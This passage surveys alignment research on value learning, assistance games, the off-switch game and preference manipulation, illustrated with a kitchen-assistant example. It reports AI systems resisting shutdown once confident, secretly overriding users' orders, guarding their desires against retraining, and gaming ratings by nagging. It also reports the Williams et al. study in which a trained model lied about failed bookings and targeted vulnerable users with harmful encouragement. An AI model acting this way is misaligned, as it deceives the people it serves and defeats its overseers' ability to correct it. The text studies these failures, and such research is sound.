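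Wentworth thinks success would be rare but unusually valuable. The system would pursue human values themselves rather than an approximation, so people could ask it to design its successor with less fear that small errors would grow with each generation. But they would have no sure way to tell whether they had succeeded, and he puts the chance that this works in the long term at perhaps 5%.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes the assumption behind the 20 bits. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he asks why the goal people intend should be simpler than similar goals. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of the other person's beliefs. A system would probably learn the bad version first, because people visibly react when they catch somebody misleading them. If the bad goal takes no extra bits to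 specify, the first informative rating favours it, and training has no good early stage for noise to preserve.

This objection is strong for honesty, where people can reward only what they notice, but weaker for the person's taste in coffee. A system that has learned to predict what happens in the kitchen can use a model of what the person likes to predict many things, including what they buy, what they leave in the cup and what they tell their friends. A model of how they rate the assistant predicts only ratings, so the system is less likely to have learned it beforehand.

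### Growing up to care about others

Jacob Cannell's proposal in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) relies less on luck. ("LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment".) Cannell agrees that learning people's values is the easier part, because an agent that grows up among others has to model their goals to predict them. In principle, designers could then replace the agent's own utility function with a weighted average of the ones it attributes to other agents.

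Connecting the two is difficult because the part of the network that represents other agents' values doesn't exist when training begins, and nobody can predict which of the network's billions of connections will hold it. Cannell thinks evolution faced the same problem and solved it with *correlation-guided proxy matching*. An older part of the brain contains a crude, innate detector for something that matters. As the newer part learns, one of its circuits becomes active at about the same times as the detector. The brain links the circuit to the detector, and the drive that relied on the detector then benefits from everything the circuit learns afterward. The link has to form during a particular stage of development, and an unusual upbringing can spoil it. Cannell mentions imprinting, in which a young bird may attach itself to a person instead of its mother.

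What an AI comes to care about depends heavily on the detector used to pick out the concept. Suppose the kitchen assistant has a built-in detector for smiles. Over 100 moments, the detector agrees with the learned concept "the person is smiling" 95 times and with "the person is pleased" only 80 times, since people sometimes smile out of politeness and sometimes enjoy a drink without smiling. An assistant that attached its motives to the closest match would try to produce smiles, the goal that Hibbard proposed in 2001 and later gave up.

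To avoid relying on the crude detector, Cannell suggests that researchers train some early agents in a simulated world, find the circuits that represent other agents' values, and build those circuits into the next generation as detectors. The match should be much closer, but researchers would first have to find the right circuits, and Gillen and colleagues could not find a practical way to search a network for a person's goals.

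The agent also needs a motive while it is still learning. Cannell would begin with a selfish drive for empowerment, since knowledge and options are useful for almost any later goal. As the agent's models of others improve, control would pass from this drive to their values, or to their empowerment as an approximation of those values. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma study, λ would rise from near 0 to near 1 during childhood. Cannell admits that the handover would be tricky. One risk is that the agent becomes capable enough to prevent it while still mostly selfish.

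Cannell proposes testing designs in *simboxes*, simulated worlds with no connection to the real one, to find those that make the change reliably. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones could be fantasy worlds with magic instead of technology. The agents would spend their whole lives there without learning about computers or simulations, so they could not behave well merely to pass a test. Human judges would score how the agents treated one another, using tools to inspect their thoughts. In one final test, an agent that has won power over its world has to choose between ruling forever at everyone else's expense and giving up its life to bring the others back. Cannell worries more about religion than about escape, because an agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a selfish reason to be kind, and the judges could learn little from its kindness.

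The agents would never see their scores, so they could not learn to please the judges. But developers would still keep the designs that scored well, and over many rounds this could favour designs that only appear kind, which is also Wentworth's main worry. Cannell also wanted to keep untested agents away from the internet, but developers now train their most capable systems on huge amounts of text from it. Those systems already know about simulations and tests, so simbox agents would need separate training on much poorer material.

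### Byrnes's reply to Cannell

Byrnes replied later that year in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's answers. He thinks proxy matching is broadly right about how the brain connects innate drives to learned concepts, and says their proposals are very similar. But he expects more work than Cannell does. He guesses that human social instincts consist of about 30 separate reactions and suspects that Cannell expects about five. He also thinks neuroscientists have mostly not answered the relevant questions. Cannell replies that working out these mechanisms and testing them in simboxes is much of the research he has in mind.

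They disagree more sharply about empowerment. An AI that always wants people to have more options later has a reason to stop them from using any up now. If someone has saved for a holiday, such an AI would prefer them to keep saving rather than spend the money, or to stop wanting holidays. Cannell answers that the AI could aim to make people as empowered as possible by a certain date, say 2048, and would then have no reason to interfere with how they used their power in 2049. It could also learn a separate model of what people want in the short term.

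Byrnes accepts that a fixed date would remove this problem. He still expects an AI with such a goal to change people wherever their wishes conflict with their power, for instance by replacing trust between friends with a more efficient system of contracts and removing people's wish for friendship. Cannell thinks a conservative definition of the "humanity" to be empowered would prevent this. But that definition would have to specify which changes to a person are acceptable, which is a large part of what the AI was supposed to learn.

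Byrnes wants people to start preparing the software and tests for simboxes now, but he would treat simboxes as an extra layer of protection. An agent that has never heard of computers may behave well in its fantasy world but differently once it learns what it is. Cannell replies that people born in the year 2000 are about as altruistic as people born in the year 0, despite everything humanity learned in between. The comparison is not very reassuring, because those people had the same innate drives and none of them could overpower everyone else. An AI leaving a simbox could gain new concepts and new powers at the same time. Byrnes thinks the tests would be most useful to developers who already had a theory of how their design might fail and could build worlds to expose the failure.

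### Attaching a motive to a concept

Byrnes also described a more direct plan in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023). It assumes that a future AI will have two learning processes, one for facts and one for desires, as he believes the brain does. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches someone a fact without changing what they want, while trying a new activity and loving it gives them a new desire.

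In such an AI, designers could look for the concept of "human flourishing" in the world model and edit the system so that it wanted flourishing very strongly. They would then stop it from learning new desires, or let it learn only weak ones. In the kitchen, they would find the concept of the person enjoying their morning and make it the assistant's main motive, without using ratings. Wentworth made a similar proposal in 2022. According to Byrnes, it differs mainly in that Wentworth expects a network to mix beliefs and desires in a single learned structure, where such an edit would be harder to make.

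Byrnes doesn't think the AI would deceive itself into believing that everyone was flourishing. Someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain is going to blow it up would not choose to believe that "the moon" is a paper circle on their ceiling, because they judge that option by what they want now. A reader replied that people deceive themselves all the time. Byrnes also asks how anyone would know that the chosen part of the network represents flourishing and not somebody saying the words "human flourishing". For the assistant, the equivalent mistake would be to attach its motive to the person saying "lovely, thanks".

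By 2025, Byrnes had become more pessimistic about the plan, even if designers found the right concept. A concept is a loose bundle of associations, and these change as the AI learns. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is nearly a synonym for "good". Suppose somebody invents a drug that makes any drink taste like the best coffee in the world. People deciding whether taking it counts as flourishing will imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel. The AI has no such feelings to consult, only the associations it learned before the drug existed, some of which fit and some of which do not. It might decide almost at random, or form new concepts that do not motivate it at all.

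One reply is that language models already give sensible answers to strange moral questions. Byrnes says that such questions are not really new to them, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A commenter on his post was not convinced, and suggested that current models reason about unfamiliar cases with moral intuitions that come from human writing and later training. These intuitions may well be good enough for most of the cases an assistant will meet. But a sensible answer shows only that the model understands the question, and a con artist could give one too. Researchers have to test separately whether the answer governs what the model does.

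Other researchers hope to find a goal so precise that its meaning could not change as the AI learned. Byrnes does not consider this hopeless, but he knows of no concept that would stay precise in every possible future, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and still be useful.

### Training desires too much or too little

Byrnes's alternative is to let the AI learn its desires from a reward signal, but this can go wrong too. Suppose the assistant gets a reward of 1 each time the person presses a thumbs-up button. It learns how much to value two things, the person enjoying the drink and the person pressing the button. After each drink, a simple learning rule adjusts the values of whichever occurred, so that their sum moves closer to the reward. At first the two always occur together, and each ends up with a value of 0.5. Later, the assistant discovers that it can get a thumbs-up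 for a bad drink by nagging. If training continues long enough, all the value moves to the button press.

| What happens | Value if training stops early | Value if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Good drink, thumbs-up | 1 | 1 |
| Good drink, no thumbs-up | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad drink, thumbs-up after nagging | 0.5 | 1 |

Byrnes calls the result of continued training *over-sculpting*. The AI's desires fit the reward so closely that the AI exploits every flaw in the reward, and a more capable system might threaten people to get good ratings. Stopping training early avoids the worst of this but leads to *under-sculpting*. The assistant still values nagging as much as a good drink that nobody rated, and its desires depend on which events it happened to experience first. There may be no sensible middle point, since in this example the assistant already wants partly the wrong thing when training stops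 early.

An AI might also prevent training from changing its desires. People who avoid cigarettes for fear of addiction are protecting their present desires from a reward they have never experienced, and an AI that understood its own training could do the same. Byrnes thinks that AIs with long-term goals will usually want to do this, much as someone leading a disarmament campaign would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. Designers would welcome this if the AI's desires were good, but if they were bad, designers could no longer correct them through training.

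Byrnes therefore looks for rewards that change desires in some situations and not in others. He believes that rewards based only on visible behaviour teach an AI to break rules whenever nobody will notice. A small, hidden breach brings a benefit and no penalty, so the AI learns to value hidden breaches in general. People mostly don't learn this. In his thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers to buy your partner a bubble tea if you press a button that destroys a distant planet full of peaceful aliens. Nobody would ever find out, yet most people would refuse because thinking about the aliens' fate is unpleasant, which means their brains penalise the thought as well as the act.

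He suggests this works through a limit on learning. Simple innate detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and train a more flexible model that recognises when a person is involved. The model also responds to thoughts about people, but it changes only while the detectors are active, meaning that somebody is there. That may be why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their absent friends, even when cheating would benefit them. A kitchen assistant built this way would learn what upsets people by being with them, and would apply the lesson unchanged when it ordered supplies alone at night.

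This is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes calls his account oversimplified. The commenter who defended language models also pointed out that slave owners saw suffering every day for centuries and most did not object. On this view, much of human morality comes from culture and argument, which an AI can learn from text. If that is right, copying innate drives matters less than Byrnes thinks, although the AI would still need a reason to act on the morality it had read about. Byrnes thinks rewards that depend on an AI's thoughts are necessary but not sufficient. Curiosity is one such reward, and he thinks it makes the problem worse.

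Limits on learning can also conflict with other safety measures. A commenter on Byrnes's December 2025 post *Reward function design* pointed to a method for giving an AI goals that let people shut it down while keeping it useful. The method works only if the AI optimises for its reward, so it could fail if designers stopped the AI's desires from following the reward.

Giving an AI human-like drives might not be enough to align it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses the possibility that such an AI would care about the wrong beings, or that its desires about how the world should turn out would eventually override its desires to be honest and helpful. It also discusses whether honesty and helpfulness among people depend on a rough balance of power. Somebody who steals milk from the office fridge has to face their colleagues, but an AI assistant far more capable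 than its colleagues would have little to fear from them.

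## Doubt, questions and correction

An assistant whose goal is for the coffee drinker to enjoy their morning can still order the wrong beans, because its first guesses about a person will often be wrong. People therefore need it to ask before it acts, wait for an answer, and stop when told to. Designers could try to make this obedience a fixed rule, but many researchers hope it will come from doubt instead, since an agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to listen to them.

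### A game with a shared goal

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made this idea precise in 2016 with the assistance game, which they called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a machine act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal that determines it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe what the two try to maximise as an expected total reward:

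$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\big], \qquad r_t = R(s_t, h_t, m_t; \theta)$$

Here the reward r at each step depends on the state of the surroundings s, the person's action h, the machine's action m and the person's goal θ. The factor γ sets how much less later rewards count. The person can use θ to choose actions, but the machine can use only what it has observed so far.

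In the kitchen, θ might be the person's preference between tea and coffee. The assistant's reward depends on that preference and not on the person's ratings, so it gains nothing by flattering the person when it serves a bad drink. Asking a question takes a moment but can improve every later drink. The person also has a reason to make their wishes obvious. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that what an action reveals then depends on what the person would have done if they had wanted something else. If they always wave when they want coffee, not waving is evidence that they want tea.

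Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive that comes with training on human approval. This holds in theory, but designers must know θ, the person's goal, to calculate the reward used in training. They can know it when the goal is a blueprint, but nobody has specified most human wishes that precisely.

### Helping somebody build a house

In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Each position in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid can hold one of ten block types, including air, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the shared reward and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

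An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to do almost nothing. Because it didn't know the person's plan, it usually placed the wrong blocks early in training, and so it learned not to build. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain reward by stopping the person from building.

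AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible moves. In tests with a simulated builder and unfamiliar houses, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. The best version of PPO built 7% and reduced the builder's actions to 191.

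The method needs a model of how people build. Preference inference usually assumes that people are noisily rational, but this assumption produced a poor model. Simulated builders that chose nearly the best actions for their goal completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Assistants trained with these simulated builders performed worst. The most useful model combined some planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people, and it completed 26% in the same time.

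Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two others, trained with methods similar to those used for current AI products. One predicted the builder's next moves and made them when its confidence was high, as code-completion tools do. The other was further trained to imitate an expert human helper. The table gives the results with a simulated builder.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
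|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built a house both alone and with each of three helpers: AssistanceZero, the imitating assistant and an expert human. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). They particularly liked how it responded to correction. If it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two of them, it removed the others. It did this because it treated the correction as evidence about the person's plan, not because anyone had programmed the response.

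The study was small, and the imitator learned from very few sessions with a human helper. The study also didn't include a comparison with the full process that developers use to train chatbots on human feedback. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one model play a user with a task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant would gain little by fooling the user, since the judge has the task description, but it could still gain by fooling the judge. The plan looks most promising for programming, where hidden tests can check whether the task was completed.

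A later, more theoretical paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), studies a game that repeats many times, in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. Its algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks, but reducing it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction of the reward is computationally intractable. The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, so it won't apply to most office workers.

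### The off switch

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being turned off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether doubt about the goal removes this reason. In their game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while a person decides whether to allow it.

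Suppose the assistant is considering an order for ten kilos of coffee beans. The order is worth +1 if the person prefers coffee and −2 if they prefer tea, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant is 60% sure the person prefers coffee, placing the order has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. If it defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the order goes through only if they prefer coffee, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

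| Assistant's confidence that the order is good | Act | Switch off | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.845 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.889 |

If the person never makes mistakes, deferring is best in every row, though its advantage shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is best whenever the assistant's beliefs allow for both a good and a bad result. Deferring helps because the person's decision gives the assistant information it lacks.

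With a person who errs 10% of the time, the best choice changes at high confidence. At 95%, deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.845, slightly less than the 0.85 from acting, so the assistant places the order without permission. If p is the probability that the action is good, L the loss if it is bad and ε the person's error rate, the assistant prefers deferring to acting as long as

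$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{L(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

For the beans, the limit is odds of 18 to 1, or a confidence of 94.7%.

Sometimes an AI is right to act without deferring to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Their main analysis assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets people's errors depend in any way on what they want.

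Designers who exaggerate a machine's doubts to make it defer more may make it less useful, because a machine that is too unsure can't identify which actions are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerated doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the doubt runs out

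An assistant can also reduce its doubt without asking permission. In the earlier kitchen calculation, each coffee on a day when the machine worked multiplied the odds in favour of coffee by nine. Starting from 60%, two such days raise the assistant's confidence to 99%, and it stops deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time. This is the *problem of fully updated deference*. If an agent defers only because people know something about its goal that it does not, it has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can from them.

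Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the machine can learn about the goal only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, study the person further, and then decide for itself.

This is a problem when an agent becomes very confident for bad reasons. An agent that really has learned what somebody wants no longer needs correcting, and if its 99% confidence is justified, acting serves the person better on average, as the table shows. But the assistant that misread a coffee lover's ten mornings of tea ended up with odds of about 485 million to one that they preferred tea. Suppose it then decided to replace the coffee machine with a tea urn, and the person shouted "stop". With a 10% error rate, the protest would be only nine-to-one evidence against the plan. The odds would still be about 54 million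 to one in favour of tea, so the assistant would replace the machine anyway.

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), errors in the machine's model of possible goals can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, if the designers gave the assistant only two possibilities, "loves coffee" and "quite likes coffee", the order for beans is good under both. The assistant can then only interpret "stop" as a mistake, even if the person has given up coffee and keeps protesting. MIRI summarises the paper as four scenarios that violate four proposed conditions for *corrigibility*, meaning that a system cooperates when people try to correct it or turn it off. Carey argues for also studying systems that would obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions.

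Researchers did not abandon assistance games after this result. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) points out that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. That is a fair point about most methods, but a weak defence of an off switch, because people need one most when the rest of the system has been implemented wrongly.

Freedman and Gleave also found that the original result depends on the game being played only once, the person being rational and feedback carrying no penalty. With a person who never errs and 95% confidence, deferring beats acting by 0.10, so the assistant will skip the question if asking lowers the payoff by more than that. But they think behaviour short of full corrigibility might still prevent the worst disasters, and the inequality suggests why. If a mistake would lose 100 instead of 2, the limit rises from odds of 18 to 1 to 900 to 1. The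 assistant would then wait for permission even at 99% confidence, provided it knew how bad the mistake could be.

### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

In the original game, the machine knows nothing that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files, and an assistant has code that may delete them. Only the person knows whether their computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

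| Person's computer | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code at once and asks only about new-version code. The person can then also infer from being asked that the assistant has new-version code. Even though the person never errs and both want the same result, the best plan has the assistant act without permission half the time.

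The problem in this case is easy to fix if the assistant can tell the person which kind of code it has. The person can then make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine loses nothing by always deferring if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if the person already knows it. But a very capable AI could not pass on everything, and partial remedies can backfire. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the best plan has the machine defer less after the person gets more information, after the machine gets less, or after the machine becomes able to send one more message. If the person doesn't treat the machine's question as a clue, better information can leave them worse off, so the machine may have an incentive to keep them ignorant.

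Garber and colleagues see reason to worry about the plans that defer less, even though these give the person a higher payoff, because the payoff may not include everything the person cares about. Somebody might mind, for example, that a program deleted files without permission, even if it deleted the right ones. The researchers don't know how often such games arise in real life, and they assume a single round in which asking carries no penalty.

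In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi responds by making deference an explicit goal instead of relying on doubt to produce it. His agent has five goals in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep its off switch accessible, tell the truth, avoid large side effects, and do its task. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in the partially observable game and extends the guarantees to several rounds. The drawback is that the agent will defer even when acting alone would serve the person better. In the file-deletion game without messages, always deferring reduces the average from 1.75 to 1. This loss may be acceptable in exchange for an off switch that works, but designers would still have to get a trained system to hold these priorities in this order, which is as hard as giving it any other goal.

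### Refusing orders for a person's own good

The design of Da Costa and colleagues has the same difficulty. Their agent would override orders it thought were bad for a person, possibly without the person knowing. For example, an assistant that had decided caffeine was ruining somebody's sleep might secretly give them decaf and continue after they told it to stop.

They suggest that such agents may need limits on their power to intervene until they understand well enough what is good for people. This is sensible, but they don't say who should judge when an agent has reached that point. The agent can't, because an agent with a bad model may be as confident as one with a good model. The person it serves is a better candidate, but the agent would override them precisely when it thought they were mistaken. The person would then see their objection as a sign that the agent understood them poorly,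 while the agent would see it as a reason to intervene. The company that sells the agent could decide, though it may profit from lifting the limits early.

Whoever decides whether to lift an assistant's limits will need a track record, but a record built under those limits is weaker evidence than it seems. If the assistant correctly predicts 300 times in a row whether a person will later be glad of its advice, its true error rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Its record will also come from small matters such as drinks, so it gives little reason to trust the assistant to overrule somebody about their medicine. It would be safer to lift the limits separately for each kind of decision, and to keep the power to restore them.

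### A model that only predicts

Another way to avoid these conflicts is to build a system that doesn't act at all. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI is dangerous as an agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals in the world, and very limited means to affect it. They also want people to be able to question its answers step by step to see how it reached them.

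Such a system could act as a guardrail for an AI that does pursue goals. Before the kitchen assistant ordered the beans, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the order would do harm and block the order if the probability was too high. The problem of fully updated deference would not apply to Scientist AI, because it would have no plan to protect from interruption.

Like the rest of the proposal, the guardrail would need a model of what this person would count as harm, and it would have to report its real estimate rather than what people would believe. A limit on each action also lets risk accumulate. If the limit is a 1% chance of harm per action, an assistant could take 1,000 independent actions with a 0.1% chance each, and the chance of at least one harmful result would be 63%. An agent that searches hard for plans the guardrail will approve is likely to find plans whose risk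 the guardrail has underestimated. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that agent-like behaviour could emerge in such a system in several subtle ways.

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the idea. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have demonstrated a complete Scientist AI or shown that one could reliably supervise the most capable AI agents.

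## Preferences that change and people who disagree

So far the assistant has served one person whose tastes stay the same. But the coffee drinker may stop liking coffee, and the colleague at the next desk may hate the smell of it. If tastes can change, or if several people's preferences matter, "what the person wants" no longer specifies a single goal. The assistant may also be able to make its job easier by influencing what people want.

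### Which version of a person counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it goes against one of her requests. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health until she enjoyed fast food without guilt. She would then be truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

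The usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their model has two main parts:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The transition function 𝒯 gives the probability of the next situation s and the person's next cognitive state, both of which may depend on the AI's action a. The reward function R_θ is the rating a person in cognitive state θ would give that step. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the ratings the person would give in every cognitive state they could reach. The designers then have to decide whose ratings count.

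Suppose the assistant can serve plain or sweetened coffee. A sweetened cup gives the person a sweet tooth by the next morning, and a plain cup takes it away again. Without the assistant, they would drink plain coffee. The ratings are invented:

| | Plain coffee | Sweetened coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from the person as they are now | 6 | 2 |
| Rating from the person with a sweet tooth | 3 | 9 |

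Over five mornings, plain coffee gets a rating of 6 each time, for a total of 30. Sweetened coffee gets 2 on the first morning and 9 on each of the other four, for a total of 38. An assistant that maximises the sum of the ratings given each morning will therefore sweeten the coffee, even though the person dislikes it sweetened at first.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table applies them to the five mornings.

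| Objective | Whose ratings count | Coffee served | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Sweetened | The AI gains by making people easier to please. |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Sweetened | Earlier objections count for nothing. |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Plain | The person's first preferences become permanent, even if they were bad. |
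| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Plain | The AI cannot help people to develop better preferences than they would have had anyway. |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Plain | Often the AI can do almost nothing. |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, with no planning beyond the next step | Plain | The AI is less capable and can still change people. |
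| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Somebody has to decide which version is correct. |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Plain | One version's objection can block everything. |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. The usual training of chatbots on human ratings is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Final reward favours influencing the person even over a single morning, because they would have a sweet tooth by the time they rated the sweetened cup and would give it a 9.

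If a person had a sweet tooth when the designers measured their tastes, an assistant that maximizes initial reward would restore it whenever they lost it, so this objective is less safe than it looks. Such an assistant can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. He will come to hate the life, but the AI will keep encouraging him.

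Having the AI plan less far ahead prevents some kinds of influence. Sweetening the coffee loses 4 points on the first morning and gains 3 on each later one, so it raises the total only if the assistant plans at least three mornings ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, real-time reward always leads to influence if the period is long enough and the changed person would give higher ratings on average. But some influence raises reward immediately and does its damage later. Clickbait gets people to click today but makes them trust the site less tomorrow, so a system that plans only one step ahead will keep serving it.

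Carroll and colleagues proposed ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight objectives. Five plain coffees are worth 30 by the person's present taste and five sweetened ones only 10, so the assistant must not sweeten any. It ends up serving what the person would have drunk without it. This is harmless, but an assistant held to the same standard might never be able to teach people anything they would at first rather not learn.

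The right answer can also depend on facts outside the model. If the sweetened coffee were instead a light roast that tastes sour at first and wonderful after a few days, all the numbers could stay the same, yet many people would be grateful to a friend who persuaded them to try it. Carroll and colleagues also find that changing the story behind the same mathematics can make an influence look good or bad. In the coffee example, much depends on whether the person knew what the assistant was doing and agreed to it. The model cannot directly represent a wish such as "don't change my tastes without asking me", a limitation its designers acknowledge.

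Some of the objectives also need a clear idea of what would happen if the AI did nothing. For an assistant that has made the coffee every day for a year, doing nothing could mean serving plain coffee or serving none.

### What language models learned from thumbs-up ratings

Language models can learn to influence people in this way without being told to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on conversations that simulated users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

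In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users discussed personal problems, and some gave good ratings when the model encouraged them to take drugs or commit violence. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to give this encouragement.

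When only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to target those users, identifying them from what it knew about them, and behaved properly with everyone else. This is especially a problem for the proposal to learn people's preferences, because the assistant needs a detailed model of each person and would also be able to tell from it who is easy to manipulate. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are less exposed to this targeting, since an AI usually knows nothing about them.

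The remedies they tried were unreliable. Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little, although the model did better on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice. When asked to write out its reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

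The users in this experiment were language models, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their behaviour was unrealistic. The trained models were small by today's standards, although the effect also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment therefore shows that targeted manipulation can arise from ordinary training, but not how often it does. A study with real people from the same period, by Wen and colleagues, found that training on human feedback can make a model better at persuading evaluators that its wrong answers are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, a milder case that had reached the public. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

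### Judging the future by present values

Hibbard had a remedy for this problem in 2015. In his design, the acting agent asks modelled people to rate possible futures. If it asked people as they would be in those futures, it could raise its score by altering them. Hibbard therefore has it ask people as they are now. In simplified form, the value of a future f is

$$U(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d(\text{now}, f)$$

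where D is the set of people alive now and u_d(now, f) is the rating between 0 and 1 that person d would give today. To get this rating, the agent lets its model of the present person explore a simulation of the future, with pictures and sound. The assistant might show the coffee drinker a morning next year when they are happily drinking something very sweet. If they find this unappealing today, the plan scores badly, however much they would enjoy the drink by then.

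Hibbard closes two similar loopholes. The agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please, because D includes only people who exist now. It also gains nothing by killing dissatisfied people, because they stay in the average with a rating of zero.

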